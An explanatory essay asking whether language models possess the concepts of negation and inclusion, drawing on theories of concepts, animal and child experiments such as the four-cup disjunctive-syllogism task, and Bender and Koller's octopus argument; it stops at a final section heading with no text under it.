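# Whether language models possess concepts such as negation and inclusion, and how concept possession is tested

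## What the question asks

A language model is a computer system that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and they use words like *not*, *all* and *bird* fluently and for the most part correctly. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a debate between researchers who credit the models with capacities like those of people and researchers who attribute their performance to shallow pattern matching. Part of that debate is whether the models possess concepts or have only habits of word use that resemble possession. The concepts in question include negation, which *not* expresses, and the concept of a bird and its place among the animals.

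*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports an error in recent models and illustrates it with two questions. A model asked "What is the capital of Spain?" answers "Madrid". When it is then asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", it wrongly answers "Madrid" again. "Paris" or "Lisbon" would have been right and, taken strictly, so would anything else that is not the capital of Spain, even if it is not a city.

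It is less clear what the error shows. Perhaps the word *not* has no effect on the model, and "capital of Spain" prompts "Madrid" regardless of the surrounding words. Perhaps the model has the concept of negation but failed to apply it this time, as a tired person might tick a true statement on a form that asks for the false one. Or the question may be at fault. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a listener might assume a slip of the tongue and answer the question the speaker probably meant. Yoon and colleagues screened their questions for grammar and clear meaning but chose not to exclude any for sounding odd in conversation, so this explanation remains open for the Madrid case.

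A correct answer would also be weak evidence that a system has the concept of negation. The system could reach "Paris" by following a crude rule, naming another well-known thing of the same kind whenever *not* appears. That rule works here but doesn't help with "It is not the case that Madrid is not the capital of Spain", which anyone who has the concept can work out to be true.

### Concepts, and the words for them

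Concepts are the building blocks of thoughts, in the phrase of Margolis and Laurence (2023), whose survey *Concepts* sets out the main theories. The thought that robins are birds has the concepts ROBIN and BIRD among its parts. Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing such a part is, and Margolis and Laurence distinguish three views:

- A concept is a mental representation, an item inside the thinker that combines with others to make up beliefs. If Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, those two beliefs can cause a third, that Dave is taller than Ben, because all three share parts.
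- A concept is an ability. To have the concept CAT is to be able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them.
- A concept is an abstract object, the meaning of a word or phrase, which many thinkers can grasp. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" pick out one man but differ in meaning, which is why it can be news to someone that Orwell was Blair.

Someone who holds that concepts are representations will look inside a language model for a representation that functions as NOT. Someone who holds that they are abilities will look at the range of things the model can do. Someone who holds that they are abstract meanings will ask whether the model stands in the right relation to a meaning, but must still explain what "grasping" a meaning is.

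On all three views, it makes sense to ask about concept possession, which means having a concept rather than only producing or reacting to the word for it. Philosophers dispute the criteria for possession, but the distinction is familiar. A small child can recite the days of the week without knowing what a week is. An English speaker and a Dutch speaker use different words, *bird* and *vogel*, for the same concept.

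The gap between word and concept is especially wide for negation. English expresses negation through *nobody*, *never* and *few* as well as *not*, and through prefixes, as in *unwise*. A system that had learned to react only to the string "not" would miss much of the negation in ordinary prose. The logician Gottlob Frege listed sentences including "Christ is immortal", "Christ lives forever", "Christ is mortal" and "Christ does not live forever", and asked which of these thoughts were affirmative and which negative, a question that counting the *not*s does not settle.

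A categorical concept, such as BIRD or CHAIR, sorts things into those that belong to a kind and those that do not. Words like *not*, *and*, *or*, *all* and *some* express logical concepts, which contribute the form of a statement rather than its subject matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Constants* (2005) illustrates this with "Every girl loves some boy" and "Every boy loves some girl", which have the same form although the nouns are swapped. "Some boy loves every girl" has a different form. Philosophers argue over whether identity, tense or "necessarily" count as logical, but hardly anyone doubts that *not* and *all* do.

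Another pair of sentences from the same article shows how the two sorts of concept are related. "If Socrates is human and mortal, then he is mortal" stays true whatever adjectives replace *human* and *mortal*, provided the same one replaces both occurrences of *mortal*. "If Socrates is orange, then he is colored" cannot be false either, but it could be if *tall* replaced *colored*. The original sentence is guaranteed to be true because all orange things are colored, a relation between categories called inclusion.

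### Negation: contradictories and contraries

Negation is the operation that turns a true statement into a false one and a false one into a true one. A truth table gives the whole of it, with *p* standing for any statement:

| p | not-p |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| false | true |

Negation also applies to its own results. Negating a statement twice restores its original truth value, which is why the sentence about Madrid with two *not*s is true.

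"Not hot" is different from "cold". A statement and its negation are contradictories, meaning that exactly one of them is true. "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold" are contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false, as when the soup is lukewarm.

| The soup is in fact | "It is hot" | "It is not hot" | "It is cold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| steaming | true | false | false |
| lukewarm | false | true | false |
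| chilled | false | true | true |

"Not hot" and "cold" agree in the top and bottom rows, so someone who had learned *not* as a signal for the opposite would give the wrong answer only in the middle row. Some contraries have no middle row. Every whole number is either odd or even, so "not odd" and "even" agree for all of them, and no quiz about whole numbers could reveal which of the two a person had in mind. A statement can also have several contraries with different meanings, whereas its contradictories are all true in the same circumstances.

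Negation in everyday language doesn't always follow the truth table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015), speakers often use a negative sentence to mean something stronger than its literal meaning. "I don't want to go" normally conveys a wish to stay, though strictly the speaker could be indifferent. "All the boys didn't leave" can mean that none left or that some stayed, depending on how much of the sentence *not* covers. With vague words such as *tall*, many people will accept that a man is neither tall nor not tall. Philosophers have long disagreed about "The king of France is not bald", because France has no king. Bertrand Russell held that the sentence is true on one reading, while P. F. Strawson held that it is neither true nor false. So negation has an exact answer when the wording fixes what *not* applies to, the terms have clear boundaries and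 the subject exists. Many sentences meet these conditions, but test writers have to select them.

### Inclusion

Inclusion is the relation between categories A and B when every member of A is also a member of B, written A ⊆ B in set theory. The category of robins is included in the category of birds, for example, because every robin is a bird. Linguists call the word for the wider category the hypernym and the word for the narrower one the hyponym, so *bird* is a hypernym of *robin* and a hyponym of *animal*.

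Three formal properties fix how the relation behaves:

- It is reflexive: A ⊆ A. Every robin is a robin.
- It is antisymmetric: if A ⊆ B and B ⊆ A, then A and B are the same set. Robins and birds are different sets, so from the fact that all robins are birds it follows that some birds are not robins.
- It is transitive: if A ⊆ B and B ⊆ C, then A ⊆ C. Robins are birds and birds are animals, so robins are animals, and nobody needs to look at a robin to find out.

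By antisymmetry, two sets that include each other are the same set, but the corresponding concepts may still differ. If every creature with a heart has a kidney, and every creature with a kidney has a heart, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" cover the same animals. The two concepts are still distinct, and a person could have one without the other.

English uses *is a* for both inclusion and membership, which makes them easy to confuse. "A robin is a bird" places one category within another, while "Tweety is a robin" places an individual in a category. Membership is not transitive, so anyone who chained *is a* sentences together by their wording alone would eventually reach a false conclusion, such as that Tweety is a species because Tweety is a robin and the robin is a species.

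### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, written P(token_i | token_1, …, token_(i−1)), where i is the position of the next token. After "The capital of Spain is", a model might give "Madrid" a probability of 0.9 and divide the remaining 0.1 among thousands of other tokens (the figures are invented). The system picks a token, often the most probable one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

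The computation takes place in a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The network maps each token to a list of numbers, then revises those numbers layer by layer. In the usual design, the transformer, a mechanism called attention allows the numbers for one token to be revised using those for others. Millière and Buckner give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention makes it possible to link *it* to *class*. Attention also means that the word *not* can alter what the network predicts several words later, though the change may not be the one the truth table requires.

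Training sets the strengths of the connections. The network predicts the next token of a real text and receives a score, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The score is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts the connections slightly to lower the score, and the process repeats over texts that often total trillions of words.

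The formula never refers to truth or falsity, which define negation. Millière and Buckner argue that the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system has come to do, and that a model trained only to predict text may, for example, come to translate between languages. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system with such an origin can only predict tokens and so cannot have the concept. Their argument rebuts a quick argument that models lack concepts, but it provides no evidence that models have them, which would require studying the trained models themselves.

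A model that has had only this training is a base model. It continues texts plausibly, so it may follow a question with more questions, as in a printed quiz. To make a usable assistant, developers train it further on sample instructions with good responses, and then on human rankings of its answers, which push it towards replies that people find helpful and honest. Many recent models are also trained to reason at length, writing out many intermediate steps before answering. When the final answer passes a check, the training makes similar steps more likely.

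If a base model handles *not* correctly, training on text prediction was enough to produce that behaviour. A further-trained model may have learned it partly from human correction or exercises in logic, so its success is weaker evidence of what text prediction alone can teach. Further-trained models are still the better guide to what current systems can do.

### Why negation and inclusion

For many concepts, such as GAME and JUSTICE, a test of possession would fail because even people who plainly have the concept disagree about which cases it covers. With suitably chosen sentences, a test of negation or inclusion avoids this problem, because an examiner can work out the correct answer from the definition.

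Negation and inclusion also apply to any subject matter. Gilbert Ryle, the philosopher who seems to have coined the term "topic-neutral", suggested as a rough criterion that a foreigner who understood only the topic-neutral words of a paragraph could not tell what it was about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the idea too vague to settle hard cases such as arithmetic, but *not* is a clear case. Inclusion is just as general, since it holds between sonnets and poems as much as between robins and birds. An examiner can even test it with made-up words. If all wugs are daxes and all daxes are blickets, then all wugs are blickets, and a model can't reach that conclusion by recalling facts about wugs.

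Finally, nobody can point at negation or inclusion. A parent can teach *red* by pointing at a tomato, but pointing at an empty chair to teach *not* shows the child a chair, and pointing at one robin after another never shows that every robin is a bird. A common complaint against language models is that they have read about the world without ever seeing it. This clearly applies to *red* and less so to *not*, although a child who hears "no" while reaching for a biscuit may be learning something that a reader of text misses.

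One answer is that language models possess these concepts, because they draw the right inferences and their inner workings match those inferences. Another is that they have only habits of word use, which give the right results in familiar cases and fail in unfamiliar ones. A third is that possession comes in parts or degrees, so a model can have some of what makes up a concept such as negation and lack the rest.

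## What it takes to possess a concept

Which of these answers is right depends partly on what counts as having a concept, which philosophers have never agreed on. Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *The Scope of the Conceptual*, reviewed ten arguments about where concepts begin and found that the arguments used several different standards, many unstated. They found agreement only on the clearest case. When an ordinary adult consciously thinks that the left front tyre needs air, LEFT and TYRE are concepts if anything is.

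Most of the criteria below come from research on animals and infants, where the disputes about concept possession began. Infants may have a concept before they learn the word for it, while a language model already has the word but may lack the concept.

### Sorting members from non-members

On the simplest criterion, a creature has the concept of an X if it can tell Xs from other things, including Xs it has never encountered. Sorting is much of what people use concepts for, and an experimenter can test for it without speech.

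In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck a key only when a picture had a person in it. The birds learned this quickly and well, and could do it with new pictures (Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable, 1976). The 1976 experiments used pictures of trees, water and a person. Some tree pictures showed only part of a tree or a tree far away, and some pictures without trees showed similar things, such as celery or a vine climbing a wall. The tree pictures had no simple visual feature in common, so the pigeons could not have succeeded by pecking at anything green.

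Many people took these results to show that pigeons have concepts, but Allen and Hauser (1991) disagreed in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*. A person can learn to pick distributors out of a heap of car engine parts by their shape without having any idea what a distributor is. Someone who knows what distributors do could recognise one with an unfamiliar shape, and reject a distributor-shaped object that does something else. The pigeons may also be sorting by appearance alone. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) think pigeons probably reduce complex pictures to a few visual features and sort by those.

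Allen and Hauser's best example is the ant *Pogonomyrmex barbatus*. When a worker has been dead for a day or more, a nestmate carries it to the refuse pile. The ants do the same with bits of paper treated with an extract of dead ants, and even with live nestmates that an experimenter has daubed with oleic acid, a chemical found in decomposing ants. In an undisturbed nest, only dead ants smell of oleic acid, so the ants sort the dead from the living very reliably. Allen and Hauser conclude that the ants recognise dead ants but do not recognise them *as* dead.

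### Neighbours and contrast tests

DEAD and SMELLING OF OLEIC ACID are neighbours, which are different categories that apply to the same things in many ordinary cases. If all the test cases come from an undisturbed nest, perfect sorting is equally good evidence for either category. A live ant daubed with oleic acid fits only the second. A contrast test is made up of cases like this, where only one of the neighbours applies.

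A high score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is present until the examiner has said what else could have produced the score. Comparing it with random guessing doesn't help, because guessing was never the proposed explanation for the ants' behavior.

The same problem arises with the logical concepts AND and OR, where it is possible to list the neighbours exactly. Take two statements, p and q:

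| p | q | p AND q | p OR q | copy p | copy q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | false | true |
| false | false | false | false | false | false |

AND and OR give the same result when both halves of a sentence are true and when both are false. Suppose a test consists only of sentences like "Robins are birds and whales are mammals", where both halves are true, and "Robins are fish and whales are birds", where both are false. Someone who took *and* to mean *or* would answer every question correctly.

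Someone can judge "and" sentences correctly when both parts are true or both are false without having the concept of conjunction, because much cruder rules give the same answers. A truth table for two statements has four rows, and each can come out true or false, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible tables. Four of these fit the correct answers for the top and bottom rows: AND, OR, copying the first statement, and copying the second. Rejecting "Robins are birds and whales are fish", where only the first statement is true, rules out OR and copying the first statement. Ruling out copying the second requires another sentence, where only the second statement is true.

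Testing all four rows of the truth table still doesn't rule out every neighbouring concept. "She is rich but honest" is true in exactly the same circumstances as "She is rich and honest", so no question about truth values can distinguish AND from BUT. More generally, a contrast test rules out only the neighbours its designer thought of. The tests of language models described in later sections depend heavily on which neighbours were chosen. In those tests, the opposite is a main neighbour of *not*, and similarity is the main neighbour of inclusion.

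### Correcting one's own mistakes

Allen and Hauser wanted a criterion that the ants would fail and people would pass. They noticed that people change their minds about what counts as evidence of death. Since the introduction of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, people have treated a missing pulse as evidence of death but not proof. Someone who has mistakenly pronounced a drugged person dead will be more careful next time. Allen and Hauser argue that to make such changes, people must have a representation of death separate from the cues they use to detect it.

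Allen and Hauser proposed looking for two signs that an animal has a concept. The animal should use what it has learned through different senses in a range of situations, and it should revise what it treats as evidence when the evidence conflicts. Vervet monkey mothers look up when they hear their own infant's distress call. In one of Allen and Hauser's imagined experiments, researchers play a recording of a dead infant's call to its mother from a hidden speaker. If she begins to search, she may think that the infant is nearby, or she may be startled to hear the call. If she ignores a call that she would have answered a week earlier, she may be treating the loss as final, which would distinguish the concept DEAD from the related concept MISSING. Allen and Hauser admit that a lack of response is hard to interpret, since she may not have heard the call.

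In 1999 Allen condensed the idea into three conditions. It is reasonable to credit an organism with a concept of X, he suggested, if it

- systematically discriminates some Xs from some non-Xs,
- can detect some of its own errors in doing so, and
- can learn to discriminate better as a result.

The argument depends on the second condition. To detect an error, the organism must compare its response with some standard other than the perception that led to it, and Allen thinks such a standard deserves to be called a concept. He meant the three conditions as evidence that an organism has a concept, not as a definition of having one, just as blood on a man's socks is a good reason to suspect him of murder but isn't part of what murder is.

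The comparison with socks as evidence of murder is of limited help, because people already agree on what murder is but dispute what it is to have a concept. Observation can show whether vervets detect their own errors. The further claim that any creature that does so has concepts is a proposal about how to use the word "concept", so observation can't establish it. Donald Davidson, a philosopher who held that creatures without language have no concepts, could accept every observation and still reject that proposal.

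Neighbouring concepts are a problem for this criterion too. A pigeon that sorted pictures by leafiness might notice that it had misjudged how leafy one of them was, and get better at judging leafiness without coming any closer to possessing the concept TREE.

### Drawing the right inferences

Suppose someone trains a parrot to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The philosopher Robert Brandom, whom Laurence and Margolis quote, points out that the parrot may respond to just the same things as a person who says it. Unlike the parrot, the person also knows what follows from a thing's being red, what would be evidence for it and what would rule it out. For example, the person knows that a red thing is colored and isn't green all over.

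On this view, what makes a concept the one it is is its inferential role, the set of inferences that it licenses and that license it. Christopher Peacocke worked this out for conjunction, the concept AND, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). His condition uses three rules:

1. From p and q as separate premises, infer p AND q.
2. From p AND q, infer p.
3. From p AND q, infer q.

According to Peacocke, having the concept means finding steps of these forms compelling without deriving them from anything else, and finding them compelling *because* they have these forms. The last requirement excludes a person who has only memorised a long list of examples.

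The rules are enough to recover the truth table for AND. Rule 1 must never lead from truths to a falsehood, so p AND q must be true when p and q are both true. It must be false when p is false, because otherwise rule 2 would lead from a truth to a falsehood, and rule 3 likewise requires it to be false when q is false. These cases cover all four rows of the table. Rules 2 and 3 don't hold for OR. For example, "Robins are birds or robins are fish" is true, but it doesn't follow that robins are fish.

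It would be convenient if any set of rules defined a concept in this way. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior showed that it doesn't, by inventing the word *tonk*:

1. From p, infer p TONK q.
2. From p TONK q, infer q.

The first rule lets us infer "Robins are birds *tonk* whales are fish" from "Robins are birds", and the second lets us infer "Whales are fish" from that. Anyone who accepts *tonk* can therefore prove anything from any truth. No truth table fits *tonk* either, because when p is true and q is false, the first rule requires "p *tonk* q" to be true and the second requires it to be false.

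Defenders of inferential role therefore need a further condition that AND meets and TONK fails. Nuel Belnap required that the rules for a new word not let anyone prove new conclusions in the old vocabulary. Peacocke required that there be some way of assigning truth and falsity to the new statements on which the rules never lead from truth to falsehood. Both conditions work, but they place part of what makes a concept outside the thinker's habits of inference. A system trained to follow the *tonk* rules without error would still not have learned a concept, because there is no such concept to learn.

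A different objection concerns how many inferences a thinker needs. Davidson argued that a dog barking up at a tree cannot have the concept TREE, because having it requires endlessly many beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and burn. Brandom sets a stricter standard, on which a thinker must be able to play "the game of giving and asking for reasons", which requires language. Laurence and Margolis reply that the dog may have a concept of its own, with inferences suited to a dog's life. Most people know far less about trees than a forester does, and nobody says that they lack the concept. Laurence and Margolis also suspect that the stricter standards are arbitrary, because one can always pick an ability that one's own group has and others lack, such as reading French or playing chess, and require it of concept users.

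On Peacocke's account, three inference rules are enough to specify what it takes to possess the concept AND. There is no such short list for BIRD, so the inferential criterion is much easier to apply to logical concepts than to categorical ones.

### Testing an inference without words

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus described a dog that tracks a rabbit to where the path splits in three. The dog sniffs two of the paths, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing. It seems to have reasoned "A or B or C; not A; not B; therefore C". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* gives an alternative explanation from Michael Rescorla, in which the dog has no thought of the form "A or B" and only raises its estimate of the probability that the rabbit took one path as it lowers its estimates for the others.

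The two-path version of this inference is "A or B, not A, so B", known as the disjunctive syllogism. It needs both OR and NOT, and psychologists have spent two decades devising tests of it for creatures that cannot talk. In a task Josep Call designed in 2004, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups, then shows that one is empty. Apes, several kinds of monkey, dogs, ravens and grey parrots have all chosen the other cup. Very young children have done so too. Mody and Carey (2016), in *The Emergence of Reasoning by the Disjunctive Syllogism in Early Childhood*, tested 24 toddlers aged 23 months, who chose correctly on 78.5% of trials.

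Mody and Carey then listed the neighbours, that is, the other ways of getting this right:

- **Avoid the empty cup.** The child stays away from A and goes to B because it is the only other place around.
- **Maybe A, maybe B.** The child thinks of each cup separately as a place where the reward might be. Seeing that A is empty removes A, but B is no more certain than it was before.

Only a child who connects the two cups with OR will conclude that the reward *must* be in B. A two-cup test cannot distinguish the three children, because all of them reach for B.

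The remedy was to use four cups in two pairs. Behind a screen, the experimenter hides one sticker in the left pair and one in the right, so the child knows which pair each sticker is in but not which cup. A second experimenter then picks a cup, which turns out to be empty. The other cup in that pair must hold a sticker, while each cup in the other pair has a 50% chance of holding one. The trial ends as soon as anyone finds a sticker, which gives the child a reason to choose correctly the first time. A child who reasons by the syllogism should choose the empty cup's partner, which Mody and Carey call the target cup. A child who thinks "maybe" of each cup, or who just avoids the empty one, has no reason to prefer any of the three remaining cups and should choose the target a third of the time.

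The experiment included 96 children, 24 in each age group. Before the test, the children practised with three cups, a single cup on one side and a pair on the other. The experimenter again worked behind a screen, hiding one sticker in the single cup and another in one of the pair. To choose well, a child only had to prefer the cup that certainly held a sticker, without ruling out any other cup.

| Age | Sure cup chosen in practice | Target cup chosen in the four-cup test |
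|---|---|---|
| 2½ | 47% | 36% |
| 3 | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | 71% | 64% |
| 5 | 72% | 76% |

The youngest group did no better than chance on the test. They had beaten chance in the practice trials and picked the empty cup only 3 times in the whole study, so they understood the game and wanted the sticker. Mody and Carey think these children may lack the concept OR, and note that children start to say *and* shortly after their second birthday but *or* only at about three. Mody and Carey also leave open the possibility that the children failed because four cups are harder to keep in mind than three.

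Leahy and Carey proposed another explanation for the older children's apparent success. Perhaps a young child cannot hold two possibilities in mind, and instead guesses one cup and treats the guess as fact. The Harvard Gazette's *How preschoolers process possibilities* (2023) describes a study of two dozen 3-year-olds who had to throw away one of three cups and keep what was in the others. As many as 95% threw away a cup from the uncertain pair, so they weren't choosing at random. Leahy's explanation is that they had already decided which cup of the pair was empty.

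In the four-cup test, a child like this would guess one cup in each pair. On seeing an empty cup, the child corrects the guess for that pair if it was wrong, and then treats both stickers' locations as known, although one is still a guess. Choosing between those two cups at random gives the target cup half the time, but Mody and Carey compared the children's scores with a third. Their published statistics imply that the 3-year-olds' 58% is only about one and a half standard errors above 50%, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average. The 4-year-olds' 64% is about two standard errors above 50%, and the 5-year-olds' 76% about five. So only the 5-year-olds clearly did better than this guessing strategy predicts. The strategy does not fit the youngest group well either, since their 36% is closer to a third than to a half.

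In another variant, by Gautam, Suddendorf and Redshaw, the first cup revealed holds a sticker, so its partner must be empty and the child should switch to the other pair. Jones and Call (2025) report in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* that children do not do this reliably until they are five. A child who stays with whichever pair someone has just touched would do well on the original test and badly on this one.

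Other evidence suggests that the inference comes earlier. Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024), in *A Continuity in Logical Development*, found that 36 toddlers between 2.3 and 3.2 years old used elimination to learn a new word, learn a fact about a person and find the winner of a race. *Three-Year-Old Children Can Reason via Disjunctive Syllogism* reports that 73 three-year-olds reliably picked the right one of two gumball machines. *Language facilitates 2.5-year-olds reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism* reports that spoken negation helped children of two and a half in a four-cup test. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* gives evidence against the guessing account. Infants who merely guessed would misidentify a hidden object about a quarter of the time, too often to work out which object a person prefers, but the infants in the experiment did work it out. The age at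 which children first reason with OR is still unsettled, somewhere between infancy and five.

Alternative explanations have been harder to rule out with apes. Jones and Call gave the four-cup task to 19 great apes, with food in place of stickers. When the experimenter uncovered the first cup, the apes switched pairs on 60% of trials after an empty cup and 69% after a full one, a small difference in the right direction. One young orangutan did far better when she searched for herself, switching on 8% of trials after an empty cup and 89% after finding food. But she could have been following a fixed rule of staying after a loss and switching after a win. To test this, Jones and Call added trials in which both pieces of food went into the same pair, so that the rule gave the wrong answer. They found no sign that the apes could adjust their inferences to the new arrangement, and the orangutan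 made some of the errors that the rule predicts.

This doesn't prove that apes can't make the inference. The mixture of trials may have overloaded them, as Jones and Call acknowledge, and their chimpanzees had done better in an earlier test. In that test, each chimpanzee chose one of two cups and then saw what was in the other. If the other cup held food, the chimpanzee became more willing to trade its own cup for a visible, half-sized piece of food, so it evidently connected the contents of the two cups.

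### Recombining concepts freely

A toddler who avoids the empty cup must register in some way that the sticker is not there. Mody and Carey point out that this need not require the concept NOT. The toddler might cross the location off, or think the positive thought that cup A is empty. Crossing off works for hiding places, but it doesn't let the toddler think that whales are not fish, or that it is not the case that A is not empty.

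In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans made this kind of flexibility a condition of having concepts. His generality constraint says that a thinker who can think that a is F, and who has the concept of being G, can also think that a is G. For example, someone who can think that Tweety is hungry and that Rover is asleep must be able to think that Tweety is asleep. It follows that a thinker who has the concept NOT and can think p can also think not-p. Since not-p is itself a thought, the thinker can also think not-not-p.

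Evans argues that a thought has parts. Thinking that Tweety is hungry takes two abilities, one for thinking of Tweety and one for thinking of things as hungry, and each should be usable in other thoughts. If a creature could never use one without the other, there would be no reason to say that it had two abilities, and its "thought" would be a single response to a single situation.

The usual objection to Evans's generality constraint is that nobody meets it in full. Most people lose track of a sentence after three or four negations, and it's unclear whether "The number seven is asleep" expresses a thought anyone could have. Evans allowed for restrictions on which combinations make sense. Animals are a harder case. Baboons keep track of each other's family ties and rank, as Laurence and Margolis mention, but they may be unable to apply the idea of rank to anything else. If that disqualifies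 them, the constraint is very strict. If it doesn't, we need a standard for how much recombination is enough, and possession starts to look like a matter of degree.

A system can also easily appear to meet the constraint without doing so. A few lines of code can combine any name with any adjective and print every resulting sentence. Evans was writing about thoughts, so a system that produces words has to be tested on whether it uses the new combinations correctly, for instance by drawing the right conclusions from them.

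### Thinking about the thing itself

Jerry Fodor thought that all of these criteria reversed the order of explanation. In his view, to have the concept of an X is to be able to think about Xs *as such*, and a thinker can sort Xs and draw inferences about them because they have the concept.

Fodor's argument against sorting uses categories that have the same members. Every triangle is trilateral (three-sided) and every trilateral polygon is a triangle, so a person who sorts triangles perfectly also sorts trilaterals perfectly. Fodor says she is sorting triangles because she is thinking of them as triangles, in which case she had the concept before she began to sort. No contrast test can help, because nothing belongs to one category but not the other.

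He argued in a similar way against inferential-role accounts of concepts. Under Peacocke's rule 2, a thinker infers p from p AND q. To apply the rule, the thinker has to take the premise as a conjunction, which already requires the concept AND, so having the concept cannot consist in following the rule.

Defenders of Peacocke can reply that a person can act in accordance with a rule without first thinking about the premise and classifying it. She may move straight from "It's cold and it's wet" to "It's wet", and the pattern of such moves may be what makes her thought a conjunction. A more general objection is that Fodor's criterion is not very informative until he explains what makes a thought about one thing rather than another. His explanation relies on causal connections, such as the one between horses and the mental symbol HORSE, and it is hard to see what could be connected to NOT in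 that way.

It is also hard to tell from outside what a creature is thinking of something *as*. Davidson imagined a dog that knows its master is home, and whose master is also the president of a bank. He said we have no idea how to settle whether the dog knows that the president of the bank is home. Laurence and Margolis consider the example unfair, since nobody expects a dog to have the concept of a bank president. Sheep can remember the faces of up to fifty other sheep for more than a year, but presumably don't recognise them at every distance. So a sheep will sometimes see the same animal as a familiar individual and at other times as just another sheep. The sheep is then thinking of one animal in two ways without using language, and the evidence for this comes from its behaviour.

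Fodor could accept behavioural evidence that someone possesses a concept. His claim is about what possession consists in, and behaviour can indicate possession without constituting it. Researchers have since tried to turn his requirements into tests of the internal states of neural networks.

### What the criteria would require of a language model

The criteria of correct sorting and self-correction are purely behavioural, because an examiner could settle whether a model meets them from its answers alone. The criteria of inference and recombination are mostly behavioural. A model's answers show which inferences it draws and how far it can extend them to new combinations. They don't show what causes those answers, including whether the model draws an inference because of its form, as Peacocke requires, or whether separate abilities underlie the combinations, as Evans requires. Fodor's criterion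 is not behavioural.

| Criterion | What a model would need for *not* | What it would need for inclusion | Behavioural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Judge new negated statements true or false correctly | Say correctly of new pairs of categories whether one includes the other | Yes |
| Self-correction | Notice unprompted that it has misread a *not*, and do better later in the conversation | Notice unprompted that it has put bats among the birds, and place similar cases better | Yes |
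| Inference | Go from "p or q" and "not p" to q, whatever p and q are about, because of the form | Go from "all birds have hearts" to "all robins have hearts", and refuse the reverse step, because of the form | Mostly |
| Recombination | Apply *not* to any statement it can otherwise use, including one that already contains *not* | Use inclusion with any categories it can otherwise use, including invented ones | Mostly |
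| Thinking about the thing as such | Have an internal state that is about negation and that explains its sorting and inferring | Have an internal state that is about inclusion and that explains its sorting and inferring | No |

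## Three answers and their best arguments

Some researchers think they can tell, without testing it, that a model trained only on text lacks these concepts, because nothing in its training could have supplied them. Others think text supplies everything needed. One defence of that view starts from the inferences that connect words, and another from the people whose words the model repeats. A third view is that models have acquired something, but it is incomplete or built differently from a human concept.

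### Text alone cannot supply the concepts

Bender and Koller (2020) argued for this in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and starts replying to A in B's place.

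The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often answered similar messages that way. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus has never connected the words *stick* or *bear* with anything in the world, so it can't give useful advice.

The argument behind the story runs as follows:

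1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between its form, such as marks on a page, and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only forms.
3. A learner that sees only one side of a relation cannot learn the relation.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meanings.

The "something outside language" includes what a speaker wants to get across and a sentence's conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses and lets people test whether the sentence is true. Bender and Koller write about meanings rather than concepts, so applying their argument to concepts requires assuming that a model can acquire a concept only through the meaning of a word. That assumption seems reasonable for a system that, unlike an infant, encounters only words.

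Most replies attack premise 3, and Bender and Koller's own comparison with computer code shows why. They imagine a model that has read all the Java programs on GitHub but has never seen one run. It would fail if asked to run a program, because the text of a program does not include what happens when it runs. Colleagues objected that shared code contains unit tests, short checks that state what a program should produce from a given input. Bender and Koller answered that a learner could use these only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. But learning to predict text may itself teach a model to interpret them. A model can more easily predict a check that add(2, 3) equals 5 if it has worked out what *add* does, so training favours working it out. Prose also contains passages that report what other passages are about. Theorems and training experiments are needed to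 determine whether it contains enough of them.

Bender and Koller also argued that more text would not help, because people always have new things to communicate and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This overlooks the possibility that it learns general rules instead of memorising replies, though such rules might still fall short of meaning. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models produce text found nowhere in their training data and that their capacity to memorise is limited.

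The evidence from children is less direct than it appears, because it suggests that they need interaction, not that they need to see what words refer to. Bender and Koller mention Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television and did not learn German, and they cite an experiment in which infants learned to hear Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from television or radio. Neither group learned from television, even though it shows viewers things as well as words.

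In 2019 Bender and Koller sent the bear message to GPT-2, an early language model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2026, according to Millière and Buckner, leading models could converse on almost any topic and reliably passed short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages. This progress doesn't refute the octopus argument, which covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Today's chatbots have had further training, so the argument doesn't show that they lack meanings. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some aspects of meaning from other data, such as pairs of sentences labelled to show that one entails the other.

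### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

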